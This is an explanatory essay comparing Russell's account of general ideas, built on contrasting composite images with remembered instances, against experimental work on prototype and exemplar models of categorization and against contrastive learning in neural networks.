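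Clara has a composite and also a vivid memory of a large bird that flew over the pond with its neck drawn in, but she has never realised that the bird was a heron. She has both images that Russell requires, but neither affects the other. Russell excludes this case by requiring that the person recognise the particular images as instances, so that the composite is "knowingly contrasted with them". Like Anna, Clara could still pass the belief test by listening to the neighbour.

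David compares his composite with the heron with the limp and the one with the frog, and finds that it matches neither. Russell expects him to realise that it represents no single bird. But David could also conclude that it is a poor memory of some other heron, just as a detective whose blurry photograph matches none of his suspects would usually look for another suspect. To reach Russell's conclusion, David also has to know that his composite came from many birds, or that it is supposed to fit them all.

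Comparing images is therefore only one way to come to believe that an image represents no single individual, and it doesn't always work. When the tests give different results, the belief test is the better one. Anna's poor memory for mornings seems a bad reason to deny that she can think about herons in general after the neighbour has explained.

The tests also give different results for Russell's own example, the friend's face. The image passes the contrast test if someone contrasts the average face with the face on particular occasions. But it represents one individual, the friend, so it seems to fail the belief test. The tests agree only if "individual" means whatever went into the composite, here single occasions. The image is then general with respect to the friend's moods and particular with respect to people. This fits Russell's remark that generality and particularity are a matter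 of degree.

Even so, the belief Russell describes is too weak to make an image general. Someone who doodles a face may know that it represents no particular person, but that doesn't make the doodle stand for a kind of face. The person also has to take the image as standing for any member of some group.

### What it takes to recognise an instance

David's case suggests that the contrast test depends mainly on the words "as instances". Recognising Monday's heron as an instance means recognising that it belongs to a kind along with others. If this requires a general idea, Russell's account of general ideas presupposes them. Edmund Husserl had already objected that theories that build concepts out of similarity start a regress. The belief test has the same problem, because "no one individual is represented" is itself a general statement, meaning that for every individual, the image doesn't represent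 that individual in particular.

Russell's causal theory suggests a reply. Recognising two images as different might just mean responding differently to them, as a thermometer does to two temperatures. Recognising an image as an instance might mean only that the image tends to call up the composite by association. A creature could do both without already having general ideas.

But then the horse might qualify if it had grown used to one tame bear and still bolted from all the others. It would respond differently to the tame bear, whose smell might well revive any traces other bears had left in its memory. Russell would presumably not call this consciousness of a universal, because he reserves that description for a reflective judgement about similarities and differences. Such a judgement seems to require general ideas already.

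This objection is serious if Russell meant to explain where generality first comes from. It is weaker against a more modest theory, in which a mind that can already judge things to be alike or different uses that ability to make one of its images represent a new kind. Russell's claim that the image needs no new general content is compatible with this theory, because the generality could lie in the judgement.

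### Kinds without remembered instances

Taine's memories of Kew raise a further problem. While he could still recall four or five of the trees, his composite could have worked as a general idea by the contrast test. Once he had forgotten them, it should have become vague again, but he says that his idea of an araucaria was perfectly clear. Similarly, some patients with amnesia can classify new things although they barely remember the examples they learned from. Some kinds have no instances to remember. Nobody has ever seen a working perpetual-motion machine, but James points out that we can always tell whether a machine someone offers us fits what we mean.

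People without mental images are an even harder case. Galton asked many people to picture that morning's breakfast table and report how bright, sharp and colourful the image was. He began with scientists and, in the report that James quotes, says he was astonished that most of them claimed to know nothing of mental imagery. One replied that he could speak of "seeing" a remembered scene only as a figure of speech. Yet these men used general ideas in their work, and Galton even concluded that seeing sharp mental pictures too readily gets in the way of abstract thought. If the scientists described themselves correctly, a person can think about a kind without a composite image or images of its instances.

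Russell requires only that we be *able* to contrast the general with relatively precise "images or words" for particular occurrences. We can have this ability without using it, and a scientist with no imagery can still describe yesterday's breakfast in words. Even after forgetting every tree at Kew, Taine could have said that the first one he saw must have had some definite height, which his sketch doesn't show. He would then be contrasting the kind with an instance he doesn't remember. But his knowledge about trees makes this possible, so the account no longer depends on stored images.

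Another way to save the contrast test is to treat it as a claim about learning. Perhaps people need to compare instances to form a general idea but can forget them afterwards. Taine's forgetting would then not count against the test, but the idea of a perpetual-motion machine still would, because people learn it entirely from descriptions.

### The evidence from introspection

Russell says that, as far as he can judge by introspection, people do contrast composites with particular images, and he offers this as his evidence. Shortly afterwards he attacks psychologists who asked people questions and recorded what they said went through their minds as they answered. He compares this to relying on a shortsighted person to say who is coming along the road when that person is already convinced it will be Jones. One of the psychologists, Karl Bühler, used trained colleagues as his subjects, and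 Russell suspects they had learned to see what their theories required. Russell doesn't explain why his own introspection, which finds the images his theory requires, should be more reliable.

Russell's remedy for shortsighted witnesses was to collect reports from people with very different expectations. Galton's survey comes fairly close to that, and his respondents disagreed. Many people outside scientific circles told him that their mental images were distinct and full of colour.

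Russell also concedes that intelligent speech could be a habit of the speech muscles, without any images. Observers therefore can't infer that people have images from how they use general words. He accepts images because we seem to perceive them, and admits that the evidence is "merely introspective".

The belief test works better because beliefs about individuals affect what people do. Anna might hear that the heron she saw yesterday has broken its wing, then see a heron flying this morning. If she is amazed that "it" can fly, she has been treating all the herons as one, but not if she assumes that this is a different bird. An observer can tell these reactions apart without knowing whether Anna has any mental images.

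### Wittgenstein's samples

Ludwig Wittgenstein made a more radical suggestion in *The Blue Book*, that the life of a sign is simply its use. The book consists of notes he dictated to his pupils in Cambridge in the 1930s, and he sent a copy to Russell.

Wittgenstein criticized the idea that someone who has learned the word "leaf" possesses a general picture of a leaf, containing only what all leaves have in common. He compared this imagined picture to one of Galton's composites. He objected to treating such a picture as the meaning of a word, but not to composites themselves. The Philosophers' Magazine reports that he had experimented with one of himself and his sisters, and used Galton's method to illustrate his subject in a lecture on ethics. He also denied that everything we call by one name must have something in common. He thought games are alike in the way that relatives are, some of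 whom share a nose and others a way of walking, so a picture of only what all games have in common might be blank.

Wittgenstein recommended replacing mental pictures with visible objects to see whether they still seem to explain anything. We can apply this to the contrast test by imagining one of Galton's composites on a wall, surrounded by the eight portraits used to make it. All the images Russell asks for are now visible, but a visitor might take the composite for a portrait of the other eight men's father, or of a ninth man who moved while being photographed. We could add the caption "no one man in particular", but the visitor would have to understand that too, since in Wittgenstein's view anything we add to a sign to give it meaning is just another sign.

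Wittgenstein returned to the subject in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In a passage quoted in Topological Media Lab's *Aphorism 70-75*, he grants that a person can learn the name of a colour by looking for what several multicoloured pictures have in common. In section 73 he also allows that there could be general samples, such as a schematic drawing of a leaf or a slip of pure green. But whether someone understands the drawing as a schema or as the shape of one particular leaf depends on how he uses it. Likewise, the slip could be a sample of everything greenish or only of pure green, depending on its use.

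This objection weakens the contrast test, because the extra images are as open to different uses as the composite was. The belief test can accommodate much of the objection. Russell introduced it as a test of reactions, and he held that we can't discover what an image means just by examining it. If "knowing that no one individual is represented" is simply a readiness to do certain things, such as applying the image to new herons without expecting each to limp like the first, then Russell and Wittgenstein would agree about which images are general.

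Russell and Wittgenstein would still disagree about what a use is. For Russell, it consists of causes and effects. Wittgenstein distinguishes the cause of what someone does from his reason for doing it. For example, a painter who has just painted a red patch may give as his reason that it matches the sample he was shown, whether or not looking at the sample caused him to choose that paint.

In Russell's example, a horse bolts at the smell of a bearskin. The horse is mistaken if its reaction means that a bear is nearby, but not if it means only that there is a smell of bear. It would bolt in either case, so we can't tell from the bolting which it means. A man who smells the skin, says "bear", and then takes it back when he sees a rug shows that he meant the animal. Russell could count the man's correction as one more effect of the word, but his account of the horse leaves out effects of this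 kind.

Wittgenstein doesn't explain how anyone comes to use a sample in a general way. He left the question of how the mind produces its effects to psychologists, and it didn't interest him. Russell's contrast may still be part of the explanation. Ben can remember a heron that limped and another that didn't, so he has a good reason not to expect the next one to limp. Anna has only her composite, so she may need a neighbour to tell her that not all herons limp.

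## Experiments on whether people store averages, instances or both

Russell's contrast requires a person to have both a composite and separate memories of some of its instances. Asking people which of these they have would raise the problems of introspection again, so psychologists have mostly studied how people sort new things and which mistakes they make.

### A prototype that nobody had seen

Michael Posner and Steven Keele used patterns of dots, which people don't already know from everyday life. The experimenter makes a prototype by scattering nine dots at random over a 30-by-30 grid, then makes distortions of it by moving the dots a little. Robbins, Barresi and colleagues (1978), in *The genesis and use of exemplar vs. prototype knowledge in abstract category learning*, used the same method, giving each dot a 20% chance of staying where it was, a 70% chance of moving one or two cells,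 and a 10% chance of moving further.

In Posner and Keele's *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968), people learned to sort distortions of prototypes without seeing the prototypes. According to the paper's abstract, they then classified the prototype more easily than control patterns from the same category. Posner and Keele concluded that people extract the central tendency from stored instances very efficiently, but couldn't tell whether this happened during learning or only when the prototype first appeared in the test.

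Their *Retention of Abstract Ideas* (1970) added a one-week delay, after which accuracy had fallen more for the studied patterns than for the prototype. The instances seem to fade while the average remains, much as Taine's trees faded into a sketch.

People may even think they have seen the average before. Posner (1968), in the progress report *Coding Systems in Perception and Cognition*, describes an experiment by his colleague Frost. People looked at a series of dot patterns and said whether they had seen each one before. After seeing several distortions of a prototype, they were as likely to call the unseen prototype "old" as to recognise a pattern that had appeared before.

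In the same report, when the studied patterns were more varied, people accepted more new patterns as members of the category, whether or not the patterns belonged to it. An average alone can't explain this, since a tight cluster and a loose one can have the same average. People must also have stored something about the spread, perhaps as a width, like the blurred band in Galton's composites, or perhaps by keeping the instances.

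Posner and Keele recognized that people could do well on the prototype without having stored an average, by comparing it with the studied patterns, all of which it resembles. As controls, they therefore included new distortions that were, on average, exactly as far from the studied patterns as the prototype was. People still did better on the prototype. Robbins and colleagues objected that Posner and Keele had measured distance in city blocks, which add horizontal and vertical movement. By that measure, a dot that moves three cells across and four up has moved seven cells, though it has moved only five in a straight line. Measured in straight lines, the prototype was closer to the studied patterns than the controls were, so the experiment may not have ruled out the possibility that people were comparing it with those patterns.

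### Sorting by remembered instances

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, worked out what would happen if people classified items by relying on instances alone. In their theory, a new item cues memories of similar items and the categories they belonged to. Without denying that people may also know general facts about a category, they proposed that such knowledge plays no part in this kind of classification.

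Robert Nosofsky extended the theory to features that vary by degrees, and called the result the generalized context model. The similarity of a new item *x* to a stored item *y* falls off with the distance *d* between them:

similarity(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*c* · *d*(*x*, *y*))

An identical item has a similarity of 1. The number *c* says how steeply similarity falls, so a high *c* means that a person keeps similar memories well apart. (The full model also gives more weight to features that people attend to.) The chance of answering "A" is A's share of the total:

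*P*(A | *x*) = (summed similarity of *x* to the stored members of A) / (summed similarity of *x* to all stored items)

The pairs of shoes, whose two category averages were identical, show what this adds. Imagine that someone remembers all four pairs and now sees a black left shoe with a very dark grey right one, at (1, 0.8). With *c* = 1 and city-block distance, the model gives these values:

| Remembered pair | Category | Distance | Similarity |
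|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A, matching | 0.2 | 0.819 |
| (−1, −1) | A, matching | 3.8 | 0.022 |
| (1, −1) | B, odd | 1.8 | 0.165 |
| (−1, 1) | B, odd | 2.2 | 0.111 |

The two prototypes tie, but category A gets 0.841 of a total of 1.117, so the answer is "matching" with a probability of about 0.75.

The model manages this without any feature for "matching" because of the way it combines the two shoes. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the similarity of two pairs is the similarity of the left shoes times the similarity of the right shoes. If we subtract B's total from A's and factorise, we get

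(*l*₊ − *l*₋)(*r*₊ − *r*₋)

where *l*₊ and *l*₋ are the left shoe's similarities to black and to white, and *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the same for the right shoe. The result is positive when both shoes are nearer black or both are nearer white, and negative when they differ. This is the relation that averaging had thrown away. If the model added the similarities of the two shoes together, the categories would tie again.

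Medin and Schaffer thought that multiplying similarities also suits ordinary concepts. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but we don't count it as one, because a single large difference can outweigh any number of resemblances.

In one experiment, Medin and Schaffer used categories for which prototype and instance theories make different predictions. Each item had four features, coded 1 or 0. Category A contained 1111, 1010 and 0101, and category B contained 0000, 1011 and 0100. The most common value of each feature gives 1111 as the prototype of A and 0000 as the prototype of B. Prototype theory gives no particular reason to expect either to be harder to learn. But 1111 differs in only one feature from 1011, which is in the other category, while the nearest neighbour of 0000 is 0100, which is in the same category. If people sort by remembered instances, 0000 should therefore be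 easier. Across four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, Medin and Schaffer found that their instance theory consistently fitted the results better than theories that add up evidence from separate features, including prototype theory.

### How instances can imitate a prototype

It is less obvious how stored instances could explain why people do so well on a prototype they have never seen, or why they forget it more slowly. Suppose the prototype is (0, 0) and the studied patterns are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each studied pattern is one step from the prototype and two steps from each of the other three.

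While memory is fresh, say with *c* = 2, a studied pattern has a summed similarity of 1.05, nearly all from its own trace, and the prototype has 0.54. If forgetting makes the traces harder to tell apart, so that *c* falls to 0.5, the studied pattern has 2.10 and the prototype 2.43. The prototype is now more familiar, even though memory holds no trace of it. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), Nosofsky argued that people may use summed similarity both to classify something and to judge whether they have seen it before. If so, Frost's participants would have called the prototype "old" because it resembled so many things they had seen.

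Medin and Schaffer explained the uneven forgetting in the same way. In their example, category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100, and each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by *s*. (This is Nosofsky's rule with *s* = exp(−*c*).) The studied pattern 0011 has a similarity of 1 + *s*² + *s*⁴ to category B and *s* + *s*² + *s*³ to category A. The new pattern 1000 has a similarity of 2*s* + *s*³ to B and 2*s*² + *s*³ to A. When *s* is 0.1, people should put either pattern in B about 90% of the time. When forgetting raises *s* to 0.4, those figures should fall to 66% for the studied pattern and 69% for the new one. (The paper prints a fall from 91% to 63% for the studied pattern, apparently an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the point.) The studied pattern loses more because its classification depended on its own memory trace, which forgetting makes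 harder to tell apart from the others.

So neither of the main findings about dot patterns establishes that people store an average. The evidence that they store instances is also shaky. People usually classify studied patterns better than new ones, even after a delay, but someone who remembered only the average would do so too. Hintzman (1986) points out in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* that the average of a sample lies closer to the members of that sample than to other things of the same kind. If we draw *n* instances independently with variance σ², the expected squared distance from their average is σ²(1 − 1/*n*) for one of the instances and σ²(1 + 1/*n*) for a new one. With four studied patterns, these distances are 0.75σ² and 1.25σ².

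Like Semon's homophony, Hintzman's own model, MINERVA 2, keeps a separate trace of every experience and averages them only at recall. Each trace is a list of features with the values +1, −1 or 0 (unknown). A cue activates every trace according to the cube of its similarity to the cue, so close matches dominate. A trace with a similarity of 0.8 gets an activation of 0.512, and one with 0.2 gets 0.008. The model multiplies each trace by its activation and adds up the results. If the cue is the name of a category, it activates that category's traces together. The features they share add up, the features that differ largely cancel out, and the sum resembles the prototype.

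Hintzman says that Semon was apparently the first to propose a full theory of this kind. The simulations reproduced the slower forgetting of prototypes and other standard findings. They show that such a memory would be enough to produce these findings, but not that people have one.

Defenders of prototypes looked for finer differences between the two accounts. In *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* (2002), J. David Smith and John Paul Minda argued that comparison with instances should make a category's members nearly equal in typicality, whereas comparison with a prototype should make typicality rise steeply towards the centre. In the small example, the centre is closer than the studied pattern (1, 0) to three of the traces but further from the trace of (1, 0) itself. With *c* = 0.5, moving from (1, 0) to the centre therefore raises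 summed similarity by only about 15%, from 2.10 to 2.43. Similarity to a stored prototype at the centre would rise by about 65%, from 0.61 to 1.

Some dot-pattern experiments found a larger advantage for the prototype than exemplar models could explain. Zaki and Nosofsky (2004) argued in *False prototype enhancement effects in dot pattern categorization* that the prototype in those experiments often had unusual properties as a pattern, and that it appeared more often during the test. They checked this with "mock-subliminal" experiments, in which participants saw no patterns beforehand but believed that some had flashed by too quickly to notice. Any preference for the prototype in such an experiment can't come from earlier study.

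### Patients who sort patterns they cannot recognise

If people store averages separately from instances, brain damage might destroy one and spare the other. Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire tested this in *The Learning of Categories* (1993) with amnesic patients, who have great difficulty remembering recent events. Patients and healthy volunteers looked at forty patterns, all distortions of one prototype, without being told that the patterns had anything in common. The experimenters then told them that all forty belonged to one category and asked which new patterns also belonged to it. The patients did about as well as the volunteers on this task, but considerably worse on a separate test of whether they recognised patterns they had seen.

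In a later case, a man with profound amnesia could sort patterns in this way but couldn't recognise a pattern he had just seen forty times in a row. Knowlton and Squire took their results as evidence for two memory systems, one for particular items and another that gradually builds up knowledge of a category.

Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals* (1998) that a single store of instances was enough, provided that the patients' memories were less distinct, which means a lower *c*. The small example can show how this might work if we add a second category, built in the same way around (5, 0). We can then compare the studied pattern (1, 0) with a new pattern at (0.5, 0.5), which is just as far from the first prototype. With *c* = 2, the studied pattern's summed similarity to the first category is more than three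 times the new pattern's, so it should be easy to recognise. With *c* = 0.5, it is only 8% higher, and recognition is close to guesswork. But the model still puts the new pattern in the right category 86% of the time, down from almost 100%. Less distinct memories are still useful for categorization because it doesn't matter which of the category's instances a new pattern resembles.

Nosofsky and Zaki also tested people with normal memories after different delays. Their results closely matched those of Knowlton and Squire, so delay alone can produce the dissociation that had seemed to require a second system. A second system may still exist, but the dissociation isn't enough to establish it.

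The task also had problems. With only one category to learn, someone could reasonably accept any pattern, because there is no rival category to rule anything out. The test may also teach people the category, since many of the test patterns cluster around one shape and the rest are unrelated. Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery made this point in *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* (1999), using a mock-subliminal experiment in which healthy students who had studied no patterns still sorted the test patterns well above chance.

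Dot patterns may also be unusually easy to sort without remembering instances. In another experiment, amnesic patients again sorted dot patterns normally but were severely impaired at learning to tell apart paintings by three Italian Renaissance artists. Two paintings by the same artist may show quite different scenes, so an average of them would contain little information for identifying the artist.

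### Evidence that both coexist

Robbins and colleagues devised a test that doesn't depend on how accurately people sort. Students learned to label eight dot patterns "1" or "2". Each category contained four distortions of a single prototype. The students practiced until they made no mistakes in two booklets, each containing all eight patterns. The experimenters then reversed the correct labels for half of the patterns in each category. A student who remembered each pattern with its label should make mistakes mainly on the reversed patterns. A student who knew only the two categories wouldn't know which patterns had changed, and should make as many mistakes on the unchanged patterns as on the reversed ones.

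When the labels were reversed immediately, reversed patterns accounted for 67% of later errors, compared with 57% for students who had switched to new distortions, which they couldn't have remembered. When the labels were reversed one or three days later, errors were equally common on reversed and unreversed patterns, though the students could still sort accurately before the change. Robbins and colleagues inferred that the students had stopped using instances and were relying on some more abstract knowledge. That seems plausible, but a defender of exemplar models could say that the students' memories of the instances had only become too blurred to be linked to separate labels.

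More recent experiments suggest that what people store depends on the examples they study. In *Training Set Coherence and Set Size Effects on Concept Generalization and Recognition* (2020), Caitlin Bowman and Dagmar Zeithamova varied how many examples people saw and how closely the examples resembled the category average. People learned faster and sorted new items better when the examples were closer to the average, while the number of examples made little difference. Their responses also fitted a prototype model more often when the examples were close to the average.

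Brain imaging can sometimes distinguish between models that predict the same answers. For each test item, a prototype model computes its similarity to the averages, and an exemplar model computes its summed similarity to the instances. Researchers can then compare how well each model's values match brain activity. Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love did this in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation* (2013), and the exemplar model matched better.

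Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova found signs that people store both averages and instances in *Tracking Prototype and Exemplar Representations in the Brain across Learning* (2020). In tests given at intervals during learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and in the front of the hippocampus followed the prototype model, while activity in parts of the lateral frontal and parietal cortex followed the exemplar model. By the final test, only the prototype signals remained.

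This is probably the most direct evidence that people can have both kinds of representation during one task. It doesn't quite show that they *store* both, because a brain that stored only instances, as MINERVA 2 does, would produce something like a prototype whenever it needed one. But Russell's account doesn't depend on how the composite arises.

### Sorting without Russell's contrast

The amnesic patients sorted new patterns without being able to recall the old ones, so people can sort correctly without being able to retrieve instances. This holds even if Nosofsky and Zaki are right that the patients relied entirely on surviving traces of the instances. On their account, the traces were too indistinct for a patient to pick one out and notice how it differed from the rest, which Russell's view requires a person to be able to do.

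Exemplar models therefore support Russell less than they seem to. They include the separate memories that his contrast needs, but in these models a person compares a new item with the old ones, whereas Russell has the person compare a summary with its own instances. Someone could sort perfectly by comparing new items with old ones, without ever making the comparison Russell describes.

Frost's participants came close to directly failing Russell's belief test. They mistook the prototype, which they had never seen, for one of the patterns they had been shown, because it was the best summary of those patterns. The same resemblance would have helped them sort it correctly, so an experiment that tested only categorization would not have revealed the mistake.

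Posner's report also describes a task in which people saw a set of distortions and then marked where on a grid the prototype's dots were most likely to be. Preliminary results suggested that they could do this without simply copying one of the patterns. This is closer to what Russell had in mind, because a person marking the grid uses the summary as a summary of the patterns. But the participants already had instructions to look for something other than the patterns they had seen.

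## What comparison with instances and non-members adds

Galton could have compared his composite of violent criminals with the portraits he made it from, which would have shown that it was not a likeness of any of them. He could also have compared it with a composite of law-abiding men made in the same way. Only the second comparison would show whether anything in the picture was specific to criminals, since features that all men share come out sharply in both composites.

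Instance contrast, which Russell asks for, compares a category's summary with the category's own members and shows that the summary isn't any one of them. Category contrast compares the members with things outside the category and shows where the category stops. The two are easy to confuse because both involve noticing differences. Someone who knows exactly how dogs differ from cats might still mistake a mental picture of a dog for a memory of Rex, and someone who knows that the picture shows no particular dog might not realise that it also fits foxes.

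### Two dogs and two cats

Suppose a network gives two dogs the embeddings (10, 3) and (10, 1), and two cats (10, −1) and (10, −3). The average dog is then (10, 2) and the average cat is (10, −2). Researchers often compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. To calculate it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists:

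(10 × 10 + 2 × (−2)) / (√104 × √104) = 96/104 ≈ 0.92

The two averages look almost alike because the first number, which might reflect that all four animals are furry and have four legs, far outweighs the second. The average dog also has a similarity of about 0.96 to the nearer of the two cats, and the average alone doesn't determine whether an animal with that similarity should count as a dog.

Subtracting the average cat from the average dog cancels the tens and leaves (0, 4), the difference between the two kinds. Multiplying each animal's embedding by this difference, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the dogs scores of 12 and 4 and the cats scores of −4 and −12, so zero is a natural threshold. This method, category contrast, requires embeddings of cats as well as dogs.

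The difference between the averages contains little information about dogs, however, because it would be the same if the averages were (500, 2) and (500, −2). It also contains nothing about either individual dog. To get that information, we subtract the average dog from each dog, which leaves residuals of (0, 1) and (0, −1). These residuals distinguish the two dogs from each other but not from the cats, whose residuals are also (0, 1) and (0, −1). Similarly, hearing that an animal is a bit bigger than usual for its kind doesn't tell you what kind it is.

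Russell's contrast needs both the average and the residuals. The average alone is vague between the two dogs. Adding the residual (0, 1) recovers the first dog exactly, and the size of the residual measures how badly the average fits that dog. But having both is not enough for the contrast. A computer file could contain the average and every residual without any program treating the average as standing for dogs. Clara similarly had two images of herons with no connection between them.

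If a third dog has the embedding (10, 2), the average stays the same and the dog's residual is zero. The dog and the summary then have identical embeddings, although one stands for an individual and the other for a kind. The same happens whenever a network forms a prototype from a single example. In these cases, only how the system uses the two could distinguish them.

### Which paintings to put side by side

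Psychologists have studied the effects of comparison by changing the order in which people see examples. In *Learning Concepts and Categories*, Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed 120 students six landscapes by each of twelve artists, for three seconds each, with the artist's name underneath. For half of the artists, all six paintings appeared in a row (blocked study), while for the other half, paintings by different artists alternated (interleaved study). The students then tried to name the artists of paintings they hadn't seen before.

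In the first round of Kornell and Bjork's test, students named the right artist for 61% of the new paintings by interleaved artists and 35% of those by blocked artists. Guessing would have given about 8%. Kornell and Bjork had expected blocking to work better, because it should make an artist's recurring habits easier to notice. Although 78% of the students did better with interleaving, 78% said that blocking had been at least as good.

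Interleaving also spreads each artist's paintings out over time, which might itself help because people generally remember things better when they study them at intervals. Kang and Pashler (2012) separated the two effects in an experiment with 72 paintings by three artists. Accuracy was 60% after blocked study and 68% after interleaved study, according to Zulkiply and Burt (2012), in *The exemplar interleaving effect in inductive learning*. When 11.5 seconds of unrelated material separated the paintings within blocks, accuracy was 61%. Spreading the paintings out hardly helped, so the benefit seems to come from putting different artists next to each other.

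If interleaving helps because it lets people contrast neighbouring categories, separating the neighbours should reduce the benefit. Zulkiply and Burt put thirty seconds of trivia questions between the paintings, and accuracy after interleaved study fell from 48% to 41%. The drop was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and the two groups had only forty people in total. Their second experiment used coloured shapes, and interleaving helped when the categories were hard to tell apart, while blocking was better when they were easy. This fits category contrast, because people who can already see a category's boundaries have little to gain from seeing its neighbours.

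Noh, Bjork and Preston (2024), in *General Knowledge and Detailed Memory Benefit From Different Training Sequences*, tested the same people's knowledge of categories and of their individual members. Participants studied paintings, each shown beside a picture of a landmark. In one test, they identified the artist of a new painting. In another, they saw a painting they had studied and chose which of six landmarks had appeared with it. All six had appeared with paintings by the same artist, so recognising the artist's style did not help.

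Participants named the artists of new paintings more accurately after interleaved study (43%) than after blocked study (32%). They matched paintings to landmarks more accurately after blocked study (29%) than after interleaved study (23%), where guessing would give 17%. The landmark result is less certain because Noh and colleagues could use data from only 19 of their 50 participants, as the rest had done no better than chance overall on the first landmark test. A second experiment found a similar landmark difference, 32% to 25%, among the 21 participants with usable data. In both experiments, memory for the landmarks had fallen to chance a week later.

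Noh and colleagues think that people compare each item with the one next to it and notice what differs. The dogs and cats show why the order would then matter. Write *m* for the average of a category and *r* for a member's residual. The difference between two members of the same category is

(*m* + *r*₁) − (*m* + *r*₂) = *r*₁ − *r*₂

Subtracting one member of a category from another cancels their shared average and leaves only the differences between the individuals. If the second item comes from another category with average *m*′, the difference is (*m* − *m*′) + (*r*₁ − *r*₂), which also includes the difference between the category averages.

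Blocked study therefore seems to help people distinguish between instances, as Russell's contrast requires. However, the students may never have compared any painting with a summary of the artist's style.

### Finding the relation that matters

Kornell and Bjork also designed a task to favor blocking. Students had to find one word that could go before each of *cracker*, *wood*, *side*, *ant*, *truck* and *arm* (the answer is *fire*). They later remembered 34% of such words when the six clues had come together and 22% when clues for different words had been mixed. The solver has to find something that the clues share but that isn't visible in any one of them, and seeing a clue for some other word next to *ant* doesn't help.

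The psychologist Dedre Gentner has argued that comparing examples is particularly good at revealing the relations they share. In her theory, people comparing two things try to match parts that play the same role, which draws their attention to what the parts do rather than what they look like. She and Laura Namy tested this on four-year-olds in *Comparison in the Development of Categories* (1999). A child might learn a made-up name for a picture of a bicycle, then decide whether the name also applied to a pair of glasses, which looks rather like a bicycle, or to a skateboard, which doesn't. Children who had seen only the bicycle tended to choose the glasses, while those who had compared it with a tricycle of the same name tended to choose the skateboard. Since a tricycle also looks a bit like a pair of glasses, the children can't simply have been adding up visible resemblances.

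Comparison can recover relations that averaging loses. Someone who compares a pair of black shoes with a pair of white ones will see that the pairs have no colour in common, and may notice that the shoes within each pair match.

The two pairs might also both have laces, and comparing members doesn't show which of their shared features the category requires. Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, addressed this problem around 1970 with a program that learned concepts from drawings of toy blocks. It described an arch as a set of parts and relations, with two upright blocks that don't touch and a third block resting on top of them. Winston then showed it near misses, which only just fail to be arches. If the third block was lying on the ground, the program compared its description of the drawing with its description of an arch, found that support was missing, and recorded that the uprights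 *must* support the top block. It learned from a near miss with the uprights pushed together that they must not touch, and from a genuine arch with a wedge on top that the shape of the top piece could vary.

A near miss is a non-member that differs from a member in only one way. If Winston had removed the top block and also pushed the uprights together, the program couldn't have told which change stopped the structure from being an arch. Even a single difference can have more than one explanation. A black left shoe with a white right one is a near miss for a matching pair, but a learner who has seen only this and a black pair might conclude that right shoes have to be black, a mistake that seeing a white pair would correct.

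Winston helped his program by choosing the near misses himself and by giving it relations such as "supports" in advance. Without those relations, the program would have learned nothing useful from the first near miss. A neural network has to develop its own features, and researchers seldom choose its non-members one at a time.

### Telling every picture apart

Networks can learn from comparisons through contrastive training. The network embeds an input, called the anchor, along with another input that should count as the same (the positive) and many that should count as different (the negatives). Let *s*⁺ be the anchor's similarity to the positive, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on its similarities to the negatives. A common form of the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

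*L* = −log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/τ)) ], with the sum taken over all the negatives.

The fraction in brackets is the probability that the network assigns to the positive among all the candidates. The loss is zero when that probability is 1, and it rises as the probability falls. The temperature τ sets how strongly the probabilities respond to small differences in similarity.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and the anchor's similarity is 0.9 to the positive and 0.8 and 0.1 to two negatives. The three exponentials are about 8,103, 2,981 and 2.7, so the positive gets a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Training pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to its probability, which is 27% for the first and about 0.02% for the second. This focus on the more similar negative resembles learning from near misses, except that such negatives usually turn up by chance and may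 differ from the anchor in many ways at once.

The same formula can train a network to make different distinctions, depending on what counts as the positive. If the anchor is a dog, the positive is another dog, and the negatives are cats and cars, the network learns by contrasting categories. In instance discrimination, the positive comes from the same photograph as the anchor, and every other photograph is a negative, including those of other dogs, so the network is trained to tell individual photographs apart.

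Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) ran an early large-scale test of instance discrimination in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*. They had noticed that a classifier trained with labels, when shown a leopard, also gives high scores to "jaguar" and "cheetah" and low ones to "bookcase", although the labels don't indicate which animals look alike. To find out whether a network would also discover resemblances between single photographs without category labels, they treated each of about 1.28 million photographs as its own category.

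Their network turned each photograph into 128 numbers, scaled so that every embedding had a length of 1, and kept a stored copy. For a new embedding *v*, the probability that it came from photograph *i* was

*P*(*i* | *v*) = exp(*v*ᵢ · *v*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ · *v*/τ)

where *v*ᵢ is the stored embedding of photograph *i*, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and the sum runs over all the photographs. Training reduced the negative logarithm of this probability for the correct photograph. Comparing every picture with over a million others would have been too slow, so they approximated the sum with random samples of 4,096.

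Wu, Xiong and colleagues tested whether the embeddings grouped kinds together by classifying each new photograph by a vote among the 200 nearest stored ones. They used category labels only for this step. The vote was right 46.5% of the time among a thousand categories, compared with 3.5% for an untrained network. Later methods have done much better, but the result was striking because the network had learned only to tell pictures apart. The votes were weighted by exp(similarity/τ), which is close to the rule in Nosofsky's model of human categorization. The stored photographs act as remembered instances, and the method computes no category averages.

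It is odd that this works, because the loss treats two dogs as negatives for each other and penalises the network for putting them close together. If the network could place each photograph anywhere, the best arrangement would scatter them as evenly as possible. The method probably works partly because the network can't place them so freely. The same weights process every picture, so pictures that look alike tend to get similar embeddings.

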